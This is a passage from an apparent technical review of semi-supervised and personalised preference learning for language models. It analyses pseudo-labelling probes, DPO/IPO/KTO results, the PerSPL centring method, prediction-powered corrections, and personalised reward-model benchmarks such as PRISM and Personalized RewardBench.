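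At 60 per cent accuracy, about 20,000 of 50,000 pseudo-labels are wrong. Galatolo and Beloucif point out that annotators agree on HH-RLHF only about 63 per cent of the time, and conclude that the probe is close to the limit on accuracy. The limit may be higher. If annotators independently match a common standard 75.5 per cent of the time, two of them will agree 63 per cent of the time (0.755² + 0.245²). A model that always followed the standard would then match 75.5 per cent of the labels.

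The obvious alternative is to ask a language model which response is better. On HH-RLHF, all five models that Galatolo and Beloucif tried scored between 47 and 51 per cent. On Nectar, Gemma 3 4B scored 85.0 per cent, better than the probe, but this test largely measured agreement between language models.

The probe was also 5 to 15 points less accurate at classifying a single response as preferred or rejected than at comparing two responses. Classifying single responses is closer to what a comment filter does, and it is the task that PerSPL addresses. On HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, the probe's errors were concentrated in pairs of similar length. Galatolo and Beloucif suggest that these are the most subjective cases. Another possibility is that the probe relies partly on length, which doesn't help distinguish responses of similar length.

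### Compared with direct training

To test whether the pool helps, Galatolo and Beloucif trained one model on the probe's 50,000 pseudo-labels and another directly on the 500 labelled pairs. They used the HH-RLHF dataset and trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. They then used another language model, Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct, to judge which model gave the better response to each of 500 prompts. The lead is the difference between the first two columns, in percentage points.

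| Model | Probe-labelled model wins | Directly trained model wins | Ties | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 47.0% | 28.6% | 24.4% | +18.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38.0% | 37.6% | 24.4% | +0.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41.2% | 30.2% | 28.5% | +11.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.8% | 30.4% | 35.8% | +3.4 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 27.6% | 30.4% | 42.0% | −2.8 |

With 500 prompts, each lead has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 7 points. The pseudo-labels therefore clearly helped two of the five models, but the other three results could be due to chance.

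The next table shows the probe-labelled model's lead over the directly trained model when the probe still has 500 labelled pairs but the directly trained model has more.

| Model | 1,000 pairs | 2,500 pairs | 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | +6.0 | −21.0 | −21.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −6.4 | −26.4 | −39.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +6.0 | −17.6 | −35.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +6.0 | −13.0 | −32.0 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | +2.2 | −32.2 | −46.8 |

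Direct training on 1,000 human-labelled pairs performs about as well as using 500 labels with the pool, and direct training on 2,500 pairs performs much better. By this measure, 500 labels with the pool were as useful as somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 labels without it.

Even this may be too generous to probe labelling. Galatolo and Beloucif report training for a single pass over the data in all their experiments, with 64 pairs per step and a learning rate that rises gradually over the first 100 steps. With these settings, direct training on 500 pairs takes only eight steps, all at less than a tenth of the full learning rate, which would hardly change the model. Consistent with this, Llama 3.2 3B trained on probe-labelled data beat the model before any preference training 42 to 30, and did about as well against the directly trained model. Several passes over the 500 pairs might have produced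 a stronger directly trained model and an earlier crossover.

### Noisy labels and the choice of training method

Galatolo and Beloucif also compared probe labels with all 50,000 original labels and with labels assigned at random. They found that DPO was the most sensitive to wrong labels and that a variant called IPO was the most robust. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the probabilities of the two responses widens, so training can fit a wrong label ever more closely, whereas IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap. The table gives the lead of the probe-labelled model on HH-RLHF.

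| Model | DPO, against original labels | DPO, against random labels | IPO, against original labels | IPO, against random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | −34.0 | +5.0 | +70.6 | +79.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −43.0 | +3.2 | +15.0 | −34.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −27.0 | +6.6 | −10.4 | −25.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −36.8 | +5.4 | +53.4 | +8.0 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | −46.0 | −3.4 | −13.4 | +15.8 |

With DPO, training on the probe's labels worked much worse than training on the original labels and had no clear advantage over training on random ones. The comparison with direct training used the same method and dataset, so some of the improvement there may have come simply from training on 50,000 pairs of responses, regardless of how the probe labelled them.

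The IPO results against the original labels look much better but are hard to interpret, because random labels beat probe labels for two of the five models on HH-RLHF and for all five on both Nectar and UltraFeedback. If IPO tolerated noise while still learning from the labels, probe labels should beat random ones. One explanation is that IPO damaged some of the models at these settings, and that random labels did less damage because they partly cancelled out. Beating the original labels would then be weak evidence that the probe's labels were good. Some of the Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 0.6B models also produced garbled text.

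The clearest evidence that the probe labels are informative comes from KTO, a method that learns from good and bad responses without pairing them. On HH-RLHF, KTO with probe labels scored 12 to 72 points higher than with random labels across all five models, and 11 to 27 points lower than with the original labels.

Developers can make DPO less sensitive to wrong labels with label smoothing, which treats every label as having a fixed chance of being wrong. Without smoothing, Qwen 3 0.6B trained on the probe's labels lost to the same model trained on the original labels by 63 to 17. The best setting, a 40 per cent chance of error, narrowed the loss to 33 to 25. The probe's actual error rate for this model and dataset was about 42 per cent.

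Nearly all of these results depend on a language model's judgments. In a small check, four people judged 250 pairs of responses, or about 40 for each of six comparisons. They agreed with the automated judge that DPO did worse with probe labels than with the original ones. But they preferred the Llama model trained by IPO on probe labels to the one trained on random labels by 53 to 26 per cent, while the automated judge preferred the random-label model by 54 to 28. For Llama with DPO, they found the probe-label and random-label models exactly equal.

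### Preferences that alignment weakens

A developer could take activations from a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, or from an aligned model, which has also been trained on instructions and preferences. Galatolo and Beloucif found that alignment moved the average activations of preferred and rejected responses up to 40 per cent further apart on the three standard datasets.

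On PRISM, the dataset with participants from 75 countries, the effect was the opposite. Galatolo and Beloucif grouped the conversations by participants' location and age, and found that the two averages were distinct in pretrained models but much closer, or no longer distinct, in the aligned versions. They conclude that a model aligned with one set of preferences is a poor judge for people with different ones. If so, a chatbot would produce poor pseudo-labels for the users whom a shared standard serves least well, and developers should train the probe on a pretrained model instead.

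The evidence for this is only suggestive, because the published plot shows a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, and the distance between averages does not reliably predict what a probe can learn. On the standard datasets, for example, alignment increased the distance by up to 40 per cent but changed the probe's accuracy by about 2 points at most.

Galatolo and Beloucif also tested the whole procedure on PRISM participants from Africa aged 18 to 24. They trained the probe on 500 of the group's labelled samples and used it to label about 27,000 pairs from the full dataset. They compared training on these pairs with training directly on all of the group's own labels. Since a language-model judge might not share the group's preferences, they measured how closely the responses resembled those the group had preferred. Training on the probe's labels produced a closer resemblance in six of eight tests, with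 the largest gain from IPO and small losses from DPO in both models. But the group could still reject an answer that resembles a preferred response in topic and style.

Young Africans also disagree with one another. Participants in PRISM rated about 45 responses each, but Galatolo and Beloucif found that performance began to rise only after 100 labelled pairs. Training a probe for each user would be practical because it takes less than a minute, whereas retraining the language model would not, as the largest one took up to 47 hours. A system could use a personal probe to choose among several responses without retraining the language model, but the experiments didn't test this.

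### Correcting the pseudo-labels

A user's own labels can also measure how far the pseudo-labels are off. In prediction-powered inference, the system assigns pseudo-labels to the labelled items as well as the pool, then uses the differences from the true labels to correct the result. *ABC-Align*, by Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), adapts this to preference training. The corrected loss is

loss on the user's labels + λ × (pseudo-label loss on the pool − pseudo-label loss on the labelled items)

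If λ is 0, the system ignores the pool. If the labelled items are a random sample of the same kind of data as the pool, the two losses in the brackets have the same expected value, so the correction introduces no bias, however inaccurate the pseudo-labels are. Items chosen by uncertainty sampling don't meet this condition.

The same calculation can estimate what share of comments a user wants to remove. Suppose the pseudo-labels mark 30 per cent of a pool of 10,000 comments for removal. The user has labelled 50 other comments and removed 20 of them, while the pseudo-labels mark 14 of the 50 for removal. The pseudo-labels undercount removals by 6 in 50, or 12 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the pool is 42 per cent.

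This correction is very uncertain because it depends on a handful of disagreements. Suppose that the user removed 8 comments that the pseudo-labels kept, and kept 2 that the pseudo-labels removed. The standard error of the correction is then

√((10/50 − 0.12²) / 50) ≈ 0.061

or 6.1 points, which gives a 95 per cent margin of 12 points, as large as the correction itself. Using the 50 labels alone, the standard error would be 6.9 points. So 10,000 pseudo-labels reduce it by less than a point, and a million more would make almost no difference. The best choice of λ would reduce it to 5.6 points.

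Frankel and colleagues prove that every correction of this unbiased kind has such a floor. In training, each step follows an estimated gradient, the direction that lowers the loss. Let n be the number of labelled items in a step, σ² the variance of the gradient from one true label, and ρ the correlation between the gradients that true labels and pseudo-labels produce on the same items. However large the pool, the variance of the corrected gradient can't fall below

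σ² × (1 − ρ²) / n

For this purpose, an unlimited pool multiplies the effective number of labels by 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the pseudo-labels and the user's own labels. 50 labels are then worth at most 67 when the correlation is 0.5, 139 when it is 0.8, and 263 when it is 0.9. The pool therefore helps most when the pseudo-labels already match the user closely.

When the pseudo-labels come from the user's own classifier, the classifier can fit its 50 seed examples perfectly. Its pseudo-labels then agree with all 50, so the correction is zero no matter how many errors the classifier makes on the rest of the pool. To get a meaningful correction, the system has to set aside some of the user's labels, which leaves fewer to train the classifier.

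Frankel and colleagues' solution is to accept some bias in exchange for less noise. Their method removes only a fraction a of the bias. With an unlimited pool, the best fraction is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the size of the bias and S is σ² × (1 − ρ²). If we apply this to the removal example and take its figures as exact, 50 labels give a = 0.82, so about 2 of the 12 points of bias remain. With 5 labels, a drops to 0.31 and about 8 points remain. In practice, the system also has to estimate B from the same few labels. Frankel and colleagues report better results than earlier corrected methods when human labels are scarce, including in a test on UltraFeedback, which has no individual users to adapt to.

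If a shared reward model generates the pseudo-labels, the remaining bias is towards the shared standard. This bias is largest for people with unusual preferences. If a user supplies only a few labels, the adapted model will mostly follow the shared standard.

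## Labelling single responses from a user's comparisons

A collection of old chatbot conversations usually contains only one response to each prompt. To use it as an unlabelled pool, a system has to predict whether a user would like each response on its own, even if that user has only chosen between pairs of responses to the same prompt. A reward model learned from comparisons can't predict this directly, because comparisons determine only the difference between two scores, not the scores themselves.

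### Scores without a fixed level

Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two prompts. For the first, a reward model scores the user's preferred response 101 and the rejected response 100. For the second, the scores are 1 and 0. The model ranks both pairs correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 1. But a cut-off of 50 would accept both responses to the first prompt and reject both responses to the second, and even the best cut-off mislabels one of the four responses.

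Cross-prompt accuracy measures this failure. It is the probability that a randomly chosen preferred response scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, which may answer a different prompt. The example has four such pairs.

| | Rejected response, 100 | Rejected response, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response, 101 | Right | Right |
| Preferred response, 1 | Wrong | Right |

Cross-prompt accuracy is therefore 3/4. Subtracting each pair's mean turns both pairs into (0.5, −0.5). The difference within each pair is still 1, so the Bradley–Terry probabilities for both pairs stay the same. But cross-prompt accuracy rises to 1, and a cut-off of 0 labels all four responses correctly.

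Scores can drift to different levels under Bradley–Terry training. If a model gives weight to something both responses share, such as the topic of the prompt, it adds the same amount to both scores, so no comparison will correct it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that reward models trained on labels for single items, such as "keep" or "remove", don't have this problem.

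### One labelling rule for everybody

Earlier methods that combine comparisons with unlabelled data learn one standard for the whole population. Most of them label pairs, which avoids the problem because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt and the unknown level cancels out. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used three rounds of self-training to label pairs, keeping only predictions with at least 80 per cent confidence. With 43,750 labelled pairs, a sixteenth of the data, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 68.8 per cent on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Adding the pairs labelled by self-training raised this to 84.2 per cent, close to the 86.2 per cent it reached with all the original labels.

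*Spread Preference Annotation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) has the language model write two responses to each prompt, so it doesn't need existing pairs to label. The model labels as preferred the response whose probability has risen more since preference training began. With 2,000 labelled pairs to start from, the method raised the model's length-adjusted win rate against a reference model from 7.6 to 15.4 per cent. Part of the increase comes from the 2,000 labels, because the lower figure was measured before any preference training.

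Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) label single responses in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*. They estimate how the scores of winning and losing responses are distributed in the labelled pairs, then set a single cut-off score where they expect the fewest errors. With 611 labelled pairs, a Mistral model reached a length-adjusted win rate of 26.7 per cent, compared with 18.2 per cent for the best rival method. With Llama 3, the method had no advantage (14.8 against 14.9 per cent).

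If any of these methods labels a short answer as good, the answer counts as good for users who want long ones too.

### How PerSPL labels the pool

PerSPL, proposed by Xu and colleagues, gives each user a separate set of pseudo-labels for the same pool. Its reward model, like LoRe's, combines a few shared functions using weights that are specific to each user and add up to 1.

1. The system trains the shared functions and the seen users' weights on labelled comparisons. It adds a penalty that pulls the mean score of each pair towards zero.
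2. For each user, it fits a curve that converts a score into the probability that the response was one the user chose.
3. It scores responses from the pool for each user. A response gets the label 1 if its probability is above a threshold such as 0.8, and the label 0 if it is below 0.2. The system ignores the rest.
4. It resets the reward model to random parameters, trains it on the comparisons and the pseudo-labels together, and goes back to step 2.

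For an unseen user, the system fits only the weights.

The penalty in step 1 is 0.01 × ((r⁺ + r⁻)/2)², where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. For the pair (101, 100), the penalty is about 101, while the Bradley–Terry loss is 0.31. The training algorithm can remove nearly all of the penalty by lowering both scores equally, which doesn't affect the Bradley–Terry loss. In practice, the pairs' mean scores don't all reach zero because every score depends on the same shared functions.

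Eisenstein and colleagues had already proposed almost the same penalty for a different purpose. They wanted to combine several reward models by taking the lowest or median score for each response, which is meaningless if the models' scores have different baselines for the same prompt. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* guide lists the penalty as an option, off by default, in TRL, a software library for training language models. Xu and colleagues don't cite this earlier work. They add a use for centred scores, which is to label single responses separately for each user.

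They also prove a bound that explains why centring should help:

cross-prompt loss ≤ Bradley–Terry loss + ¼ × variance of the pair means

The cross-prompt loss is the Bradley–Terry loss for a preferred and a rejected response drawn from two different comparisons. If all pairs have the same mean score, the variance of those means is zero, and a model that ranks responses well within prompts must also rank them well across prompts. The bound can be very loose. In the example with scores of 101, 100, 1 and 0, the bound is about 625, while the cross-prompt loss is about 25.

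### Opposite labels for the same response

The curve in step 2 comes from isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the score rises. Every response the user chose counts as 1, and every one they rejected counts as 0. Suppose a user has made four comparisons, which give eight scores.

| Score | −1.6 | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
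| User's choice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted probability | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The response with a score of −0.3 was chosen and the one with 0.4 was rejected, so the values would fall from 1 to 0 as the score rises. The method replaces both with their average, 0.5.

Suppose one shared function rewards brevity and another rewards detail. A terse response in the pool scores 2 on the first and −2 on the second. For simplicity, assume three users have the same curve.

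| User | Weight on brevity | Weight on detail | Score | Probability | Pseudo-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | −1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | None |

In the next round, each pseudo-label acts like a comparison with an imaginary response. This response has the lowest score at which the user's curve reaches 0.5, which is −0.3 in this example. User A's label therefore pushes the terse response's score up with a weight of 0.18, and user B's pushes it down with a weight of 0.29. As in other self-training, this makes the model's existing predictions more confident.

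The system fits each curve to the same comparisons that trained the reward model, which can make the model look more reliable than it is. In the HelpSteer2 experiment, the five shared functions have 20,480 parameters in total, but the seen users supply only 2,500 comparisons. The model could fit nearly all of these, and the curve would then jump from 0 to 1, leaving few responses uncertain. This may be why ignoring uncertain responses makes so little difference. When Xu and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.5, so that almost every response got a label, accuracy fell by only 0.19 points.

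### Better is not the same as good enough

A pseudo-label of 1 means that a response resembles those the user chose over an alternative, though the user may have disliked both responses in a pair. Centring gives the better response in each pair a positive score and the other a negative one, even when both are terrible or both are excellent.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, deal with this by letting annotators reject all the responses. Rejection has a fixed score of 0, so the probability that an annotator rejects two responses with scores r(a) and r(b) is

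1 / (1 + exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

The annotator rejects both responses 21 per cent of the time if their scores are 1 and 0, and 67 per cent of the time if they are −1 and −2. The scores differ by 1 in both cases, so an ordinary comparison couldn't distinguish the two cases. With the option to reject both, a positive score means that the response is acceptable for that prompt. In a test on film reviews, a system that used this information to withhold poor responses made 70 per cent fewer false acceptances than one that always showed the highest-scoring response.

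PerSPL could use such comparisons, but Xu and colleagues didn't test that. The current method is better suited to ranking draft replies than to filtering comments.

### Results on four benchmarks

Xu and colleagues tested PerSPL on four datasets. The first two have simulated users, and the other two have real ones.

| Dataset | Seen and unseen users | Comparisons per seen user | Comparisons per unseen user | Responses in the pool |
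|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | 100 and 100 | 45 | 9 | 5,000 |
| HelpSteer2 | 50 and 50 | 50 | 10 | 50,000 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 20 and 20 | 100 or 150 | 50 | 149,632 |
| Chatbot Arena | 19 and 19 | 25 | 12 | 3,166 |

HelpSteer2 contains only about 21,000 responses, so its reported pool of 50,000 must include repeats or responses from elsewhere. The system also uses much less of the pool than the reported sizes suggest, scoring 1,000 responses per user, or at most 100 on Chatbot Arena, each time it updates the pseudo-labels.

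The next table gives pairwise accuracy for seen users, then unseen users, averaged over five runs. The Reddit TL;DR results use 100 comparisons per seen user.

| Model | PersonalLLM | HelpSteer2 | Reddit TL;DR | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 81.6 / 82.4 | 67.0 / 67.4 | 64.5 / 64.6 | 80.3 / 76.9 |
| Shared reward model | 88.8 / 89.0 | 63.0 / 63.2 | 63.2 / 64.3 | 80.3 / 78.1 |
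| LoRe | 94.6 / 94.0 | 69.6 / 70.1 | 65.3 / 68.4 | 81.3 / 78.4 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 91.6 / 92.0 | 70.7 / 70.9 | 70.0 / 69.8 | 80.7 / 77.2 |
| PerSPL | 95.7 / 95.5 | 71.6 / 71.2 | 70.7 / 70.1 | 83.0 / 81.0 |

PerSPL has the highest average in every column, but often by very little. On HelpSteer2 and Reddit TL;DR, including the settings not shown here, its lead over the next-best method is 0.78 to 1.22 points for seen users and 0.35 to 0.74 for unseen users.

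Xu and colleagues report that most of these leads are statistically distinguishable from zero. However, they computed their intervals by resampling the differences in five runs, and such an interval always lies above zero if PerSPL leads in all five. If the two methods were equally good, PerSPL would still have a 1 in 32 chance of leading in all five runs.

The leads on Chatbot Arena are larger, at 1.7 points for seen users and 2.7 for unseen users. But the test set contains only 571 comparisons by 38 people, so the average lead of 2.2 points amounts to about a dozen comparisons. All five runs use the same people and test comparisons and change only which users count as seen, so averaging the runs can't remove luck in the choice of test comparisons.

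VPL and PAL were also at a disadvantage because they ran on GPT-2 and OPT-350M, which are far smaller than the 8-billion-parameter reward model that supplied PerSPL's embeddings. They scored 56.9 and 56.4 per cent on unseen Reddit users, well below the 64.6 per cent of the existing reward model, which was not trained on these users' comparisons.

The shared reward model seems weak as well. On HelpSteer2, training it on users' comparisons made it four points worse than the existing reward model it started from. On Reddit TL;DR, with 100 comparisons per seen user, it was also slightly worse. These results are therefore a poor guide to how much personalisation improves on a well-trained shared model.

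### What the pool contributes

PerSPL and the other methods also differ in their training settings, so comparing them doesn't show how much the unlabelled responses help. Xu and colleagues therefore switched centring and the pool on and off separately. The table shows accuracy for seen users. The "more varied" simulated users have weights concentrated on fewer attributes, so they disagree more.

| Version | HelpSteer2, less varied users | HelpSteer2, more varied users | Reddit TL;DR, 100 comparisons | Reddit TL;DR, 150 comparisons |
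|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 70.9 | 65.4 | 69.5 | 69.0 |
| With centring | 70.9 | 65.5 | 69.4 | 69.1 |
| With the pool | 66.5 | 62.5 | 63.7 | 62.5 |
| With both | 71.6 | 66.0 | 70.7 | 70.9 |

Adding the pool lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points without centring, but raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with centring. Centring alone made almost no difference, as expected for a penalty that doesn't change score differences within pairs. These results are the strongest evidence that the undetermined level is an obstacle and that centring helps to overcome it. When scores for different prompts are at different levels, many pseudo-labels reflect which prompt a response answers, and the model learns from those errors in the next round of training.

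The explanation has better support on HelpSteer2 than on Reddit TL;DR. In a separate check of models trained only on comparisons, centring raised the precision of the most confident tenth of pseudo-labels by 2.2 points on HelpSteer2. A similar measure fell by 1.2 points (±3.7) on Reddit TL;DR, although centring and the pool together helped most on that dataset.

The version trained only on comparisons comes within two points of the full method. It uses the same kind of reward model as LoRe, yet it beats the LoRe results in the benchmark by 0.9 to 4.2 points for seen users. Most of PerSPL's lead over LoRe in these settings must therefore come from other differences in training. The LoRe results on Reddit TL;DR are odd, since the model did three points better on unseen users than on the users it had trained on.

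The pool added only 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.0 points for unseen users in the four settings, and only the 0.6 was distinguishable from zero, even though these users have the fewest labels and should have the most to gain. One reason may be that there is so little left to learn about a new user. On Reddit TL;DR, the two shared functions have weights that add up to 1, so a single number describes each user. More genuine labels didn't help much either. On HelpSteer2, giving each unseen user 50 comparisons instead of 10 raised PerSPL's average accuracy from 65.5 to 66.0 per cent.

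The pool helped He and colleagues far more, and they gained 15 points on RewardBench. Their Llama model scored close to chance on that test before training, so it still had general preferences to learn. PerSPL starts from the embeddings of a reward model that has already learned these preferences, so the pool can add only what distinguishes one user from another.

Xu and colleagues ran no such test on Chatbot Arena, so nobody knows whether the pool produced PerSPL's larger lead there.

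### Wrong labels and unfamiliar responses

In another experiment on HelpSteer2, Xu and colleagues reversed a share of the users' choices at random. PerSPL's lead over Meta Reward Modeling grew with that share, from 0.8 points with no reversals to 5.1 points at 40 per cent and 6.7 points at 50 per cent. They present this as robustness to noise, but at 50 per cent the choices contain no information about what the user prefers, so the lead must come from something else, such as the embeddings, the random starting parameters or chance. The same source may account for part of the lead at 40 per cent.

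Lee and colleagues' method shows a similar pattern. In a test where the rule was to prefer the shortest word in the prompt to the longest, they gave it ten labelled pairs but reversed the preference in half of them, so the pairs supported the rule and its opposite equally. The method still scored 75.7 per cent, against 59.4 per cent for the best competing methods.

The last experiment tested whether the pool still helps when its responses come from language models that are absent from the labelled comparisons. Xu and colleagues used PersonalLLM and reversed 20 per cent of the choices, because accuracy with correct labels was too close to 100 per cent to leave much room for improvement. The labelled comparisons used responses from six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. They then replaced a growing share of the pool with responses from two other models, Command R+ and GPT-4 Turbo. Gains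 are measured against training on the comparisons alone, with centring.

| Share of pool from unfamiliar models | Gain from the pool |
|---|---|
| 0% | +3.21 |
| 25% | +3.07 |
| 50% | +2.14 |
| 75% | +1.22 |
| 100% | +0.66 |

The gain of 3.21 points is larger than any in the earlier test of the pool, perhaps because the pseudo-labels helped correct the reversed choices. With a completely unfamiliar pool, accuracy rose from 80.3 to 81.9 per cent for seen users but fell slightly, from 82.7 to 82.5 per cent, for unseen users. A chatbot provider would face this situation after replacing its language model, because the users' comparisons would involve the old model's responses and the pool would fill with the new model's.

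## When personalisation improves on a shared model, and what it costs

Whether a personalised model predicts a user's choices better than a shared one depends on how much users differ, how consistently each user chooses, and how many judgments each supplies. Suppose answers differ only in being short or long, and every user chooses the length they prefer 80 per cent of the time. The shared model always predicts the length most users prefer, while the personal model predicts the length the user picked more often in their own labelled comparisons. The table shows the share of future choices each model predicts correctly.

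| Model | 60% of users prefer short answers | 90% of users prefer short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 56.0% | 74.0% |
| Personal, 1 comparison | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| Personal, 3 comparisons | 73.8% | 73.8% |
| Personal, 5 comparisons | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| Certain of the user's taste | 80.0% | 80.0% |

When users split 60/40, one comparison from each user is enough to beat the shared model. When they split 90/10, three comparisons each are not quite enough, and five improve on the shared model by only 2.5 points. Real users differ in many ways at once, so they have to supply more comparisons than this.

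### The room for personalisation

The room for personalisation is the gap between users' consistency and the shared model's accuracy. In the example, it is 24 points when users split 60/40 and 6 points when they split 90/10. For three datasets, Dong and colleagues report how often each user agrees with the majority, which indicates how well an ideal shared model could do. The last column is users' consistency minus this agreement rate.

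| Dataset | Agreement with the majority | Consistency | Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR | 81–87% | 90% (assumed) | 3–9 points |
| P-SOUPS | 51–59% | 100% (simulated) | 41–49 points |
| PersonalLLM | 33–93% | 100% (simulated) | 7–67 points |

The estimate for Reddit TL;DR, the only dataset here with real people, is rough. Each of its five annotators helps to form the majority, which makes agreement look higher. Even if all five chose by tossing coins, each would match the majority 69 per cent of the time. Cai and colleagues' shared model predicted 67.8 per cent of unseen Reddit annotators' choices, apparently 22 points below the majority vote, but much of that gap might close if the model learned the common preferences better.

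The 90 per cent figure is a guess at the upper limit of human consistency. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about people, measured consistency directly by having ten participants judge the same pairs of responses again after three days. They preferred the same response in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. With so few people, the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. Judgments of "slightly better" were so unstable that the researchers tested their models only on pairs where participants had called one response "much better".

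If users repeat their choices 68 per cent of the time, the highest accuracy a model can reach is between 68 and 80 per cent. It is 80 per cent for the users in the example, who choose according to their taste 80 per cent of the time and so repeat a choice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. It would be 68 per cent if users were certain about some pairs and chose at random on the rest. For a repeat rate of 90 per cent, the limit is between 90 and 95 per cent. If the Reddit annotators were as inconsistent as these ten participants, personalisation would have little or no room to improve on a shared model for that dataset.

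### Eight methods on three datasets

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on these datasets, using Llama 2 7B, a language model from 2023, as the base. The methods included VPL, GPO and an ordinary shared reward model. The other main methods worked as follows.

- Individual reward models are separate copies of the language model, each fine-tuned on one user's comparisons.
- A conditional reward model is a single model that reads the user's identification number before the prompt.
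- The personalised reward model, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2024, learns a list of numbers for each user together with the shared parameters. Its loss is a weighted average of two losses, one for predictions about the particular user and one for predictions about a generic user.
- Retrieval puts the user's three most relevant earlier comparisons into a language model's prompt and asks it to predict the next choice.

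The personalised reward model had the highest average accuracy on all three datasets, up to 6 per cent above the individual reward models, which came second. Where users strongly disagreed, the best and worst methods differed by as much as 36 per cent. On Reddit TL;DR, where there was little room for personalisation, all the methods except retrieval performed about equally well. Retrieval was close to chance on all three datasets. On P-SOUPS, the conditional model and GPO couldn't represent the disagreement between users, so they failed to learn individual preferences however many comparisons they received.

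Individual models look strong on P-SOUPS partly because it has about 53,000 samples for six users, or nearly 9,000 each, far more than most people would supply.

A shared model can have high average accuracy and still fail unusual users. One of the eight simulated users in PersonalLLM agreed with the majority only 33 per cent of the time. The shared model failed this user, the individual model served them well, and the personalised reward model only partly succeeded. If a shared model were right 90 per cent of the time for the other seven users and 33 per cent for this one, its average would still be 83 per cent. Predicting the opposite of the majority's choice would be right 67 per cent of the time for this user, so they are not hard to predict.

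Dong and colleagues also gave the methods 30, 100 or 300 comparisons from each new PersonalLLM user. GPO came close to the accuracy of individual models trained on the users' full data. Using the model of the most similar existing user was barely better than using the shared model. PersonalLLM's users are simulated and never contradict themselves, so 30 of their comparisons are more informative than 30 from a person. In Cai and colleagues' later test on real Reddit annotators, GPO had almost no advantage over the shared model.

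### Gains among real users

Three research groups have tested shared and personalised models on unseen PRISM users. Two of them are Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EpiPersona*, and Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*. The EpiPersona method is meant to separate a user's lasting traits from the circumstances of one conversation. It assigns the user's earlier comparisons to the nearest entries in a single "codebook" of traits used for all users, then combines these entries with the current conversation. The table gives pairwise accuracy.

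| Study | Shared model | Best personalised model |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | 64.2% | 64.9% |
| Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 3-billion-parameter base | 56.6% | 60.2% |
| Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 8-billion-parameter base | 57.1% | 58.5% |
| Rezk and colleagues | 64.5% | 62.7% |

The test sets and base models differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The 3.6-point lead in the second row is the only one clearly larger than its reported margins of error, and the shared model in that row was weak. In the first three rows, the best personalised method is also the researchers' own. Rezk and colleagues were not promoting a reward model, and every personalised method in their test did worse than the shared one. They attribute earlier, more favourable results to code that doesn't reproduce published figures, missing shared baselines and inconsistent choices of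 dataset.

Personalisation did much better in their other test, on a version of Reddit TL;DR with two simple styles of preference. PAL reached 87.0 per cent and LoRe 82.6 per cent, against 73.7 per cent for the shared model. As in Dong and colleagues' results, personalised models gain a lot when users differ in a few clear ways and supply enough comparisons to show their preferences. PRISM users supply few comparisons on scattered topics, and the gains are small or negative. For real users, PerSPL's advantage over other personalised methods was also about a point or less, except for a larger lead on Chatbot Arena.

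### Testing models on individual needs

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to build a test that a reward model couldn't pass by judging general quality alone. They took 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle or society, each from a different user and with a list of that user's criteria for an answer. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then wrote one response that followed the criteria and another that deliberately avoided them. A reward model has to score the first response higher.

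Five annotators rated the responses from 1 to 5, and the researchers regenerated those that drew complaints. On the user's criteria, the chosen responses scored between 4.84 and 4.93, and the rejected ones between 1.44 and 1.49. The chosen responses were also better on every general measure, scoring 4.9 or more on factuality, relevance and helpfulness, while the rejected ones scored 4.3 to 4.7. On questions about society, the difference in helpfulness was 0.67 points. Ma and colleagues nevertheless conclude that only personal preference separates the responses.

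| Model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 70.9% | 66.8% |
| InternLM2 7B, a reward model | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, given the user's criteria | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.6% |

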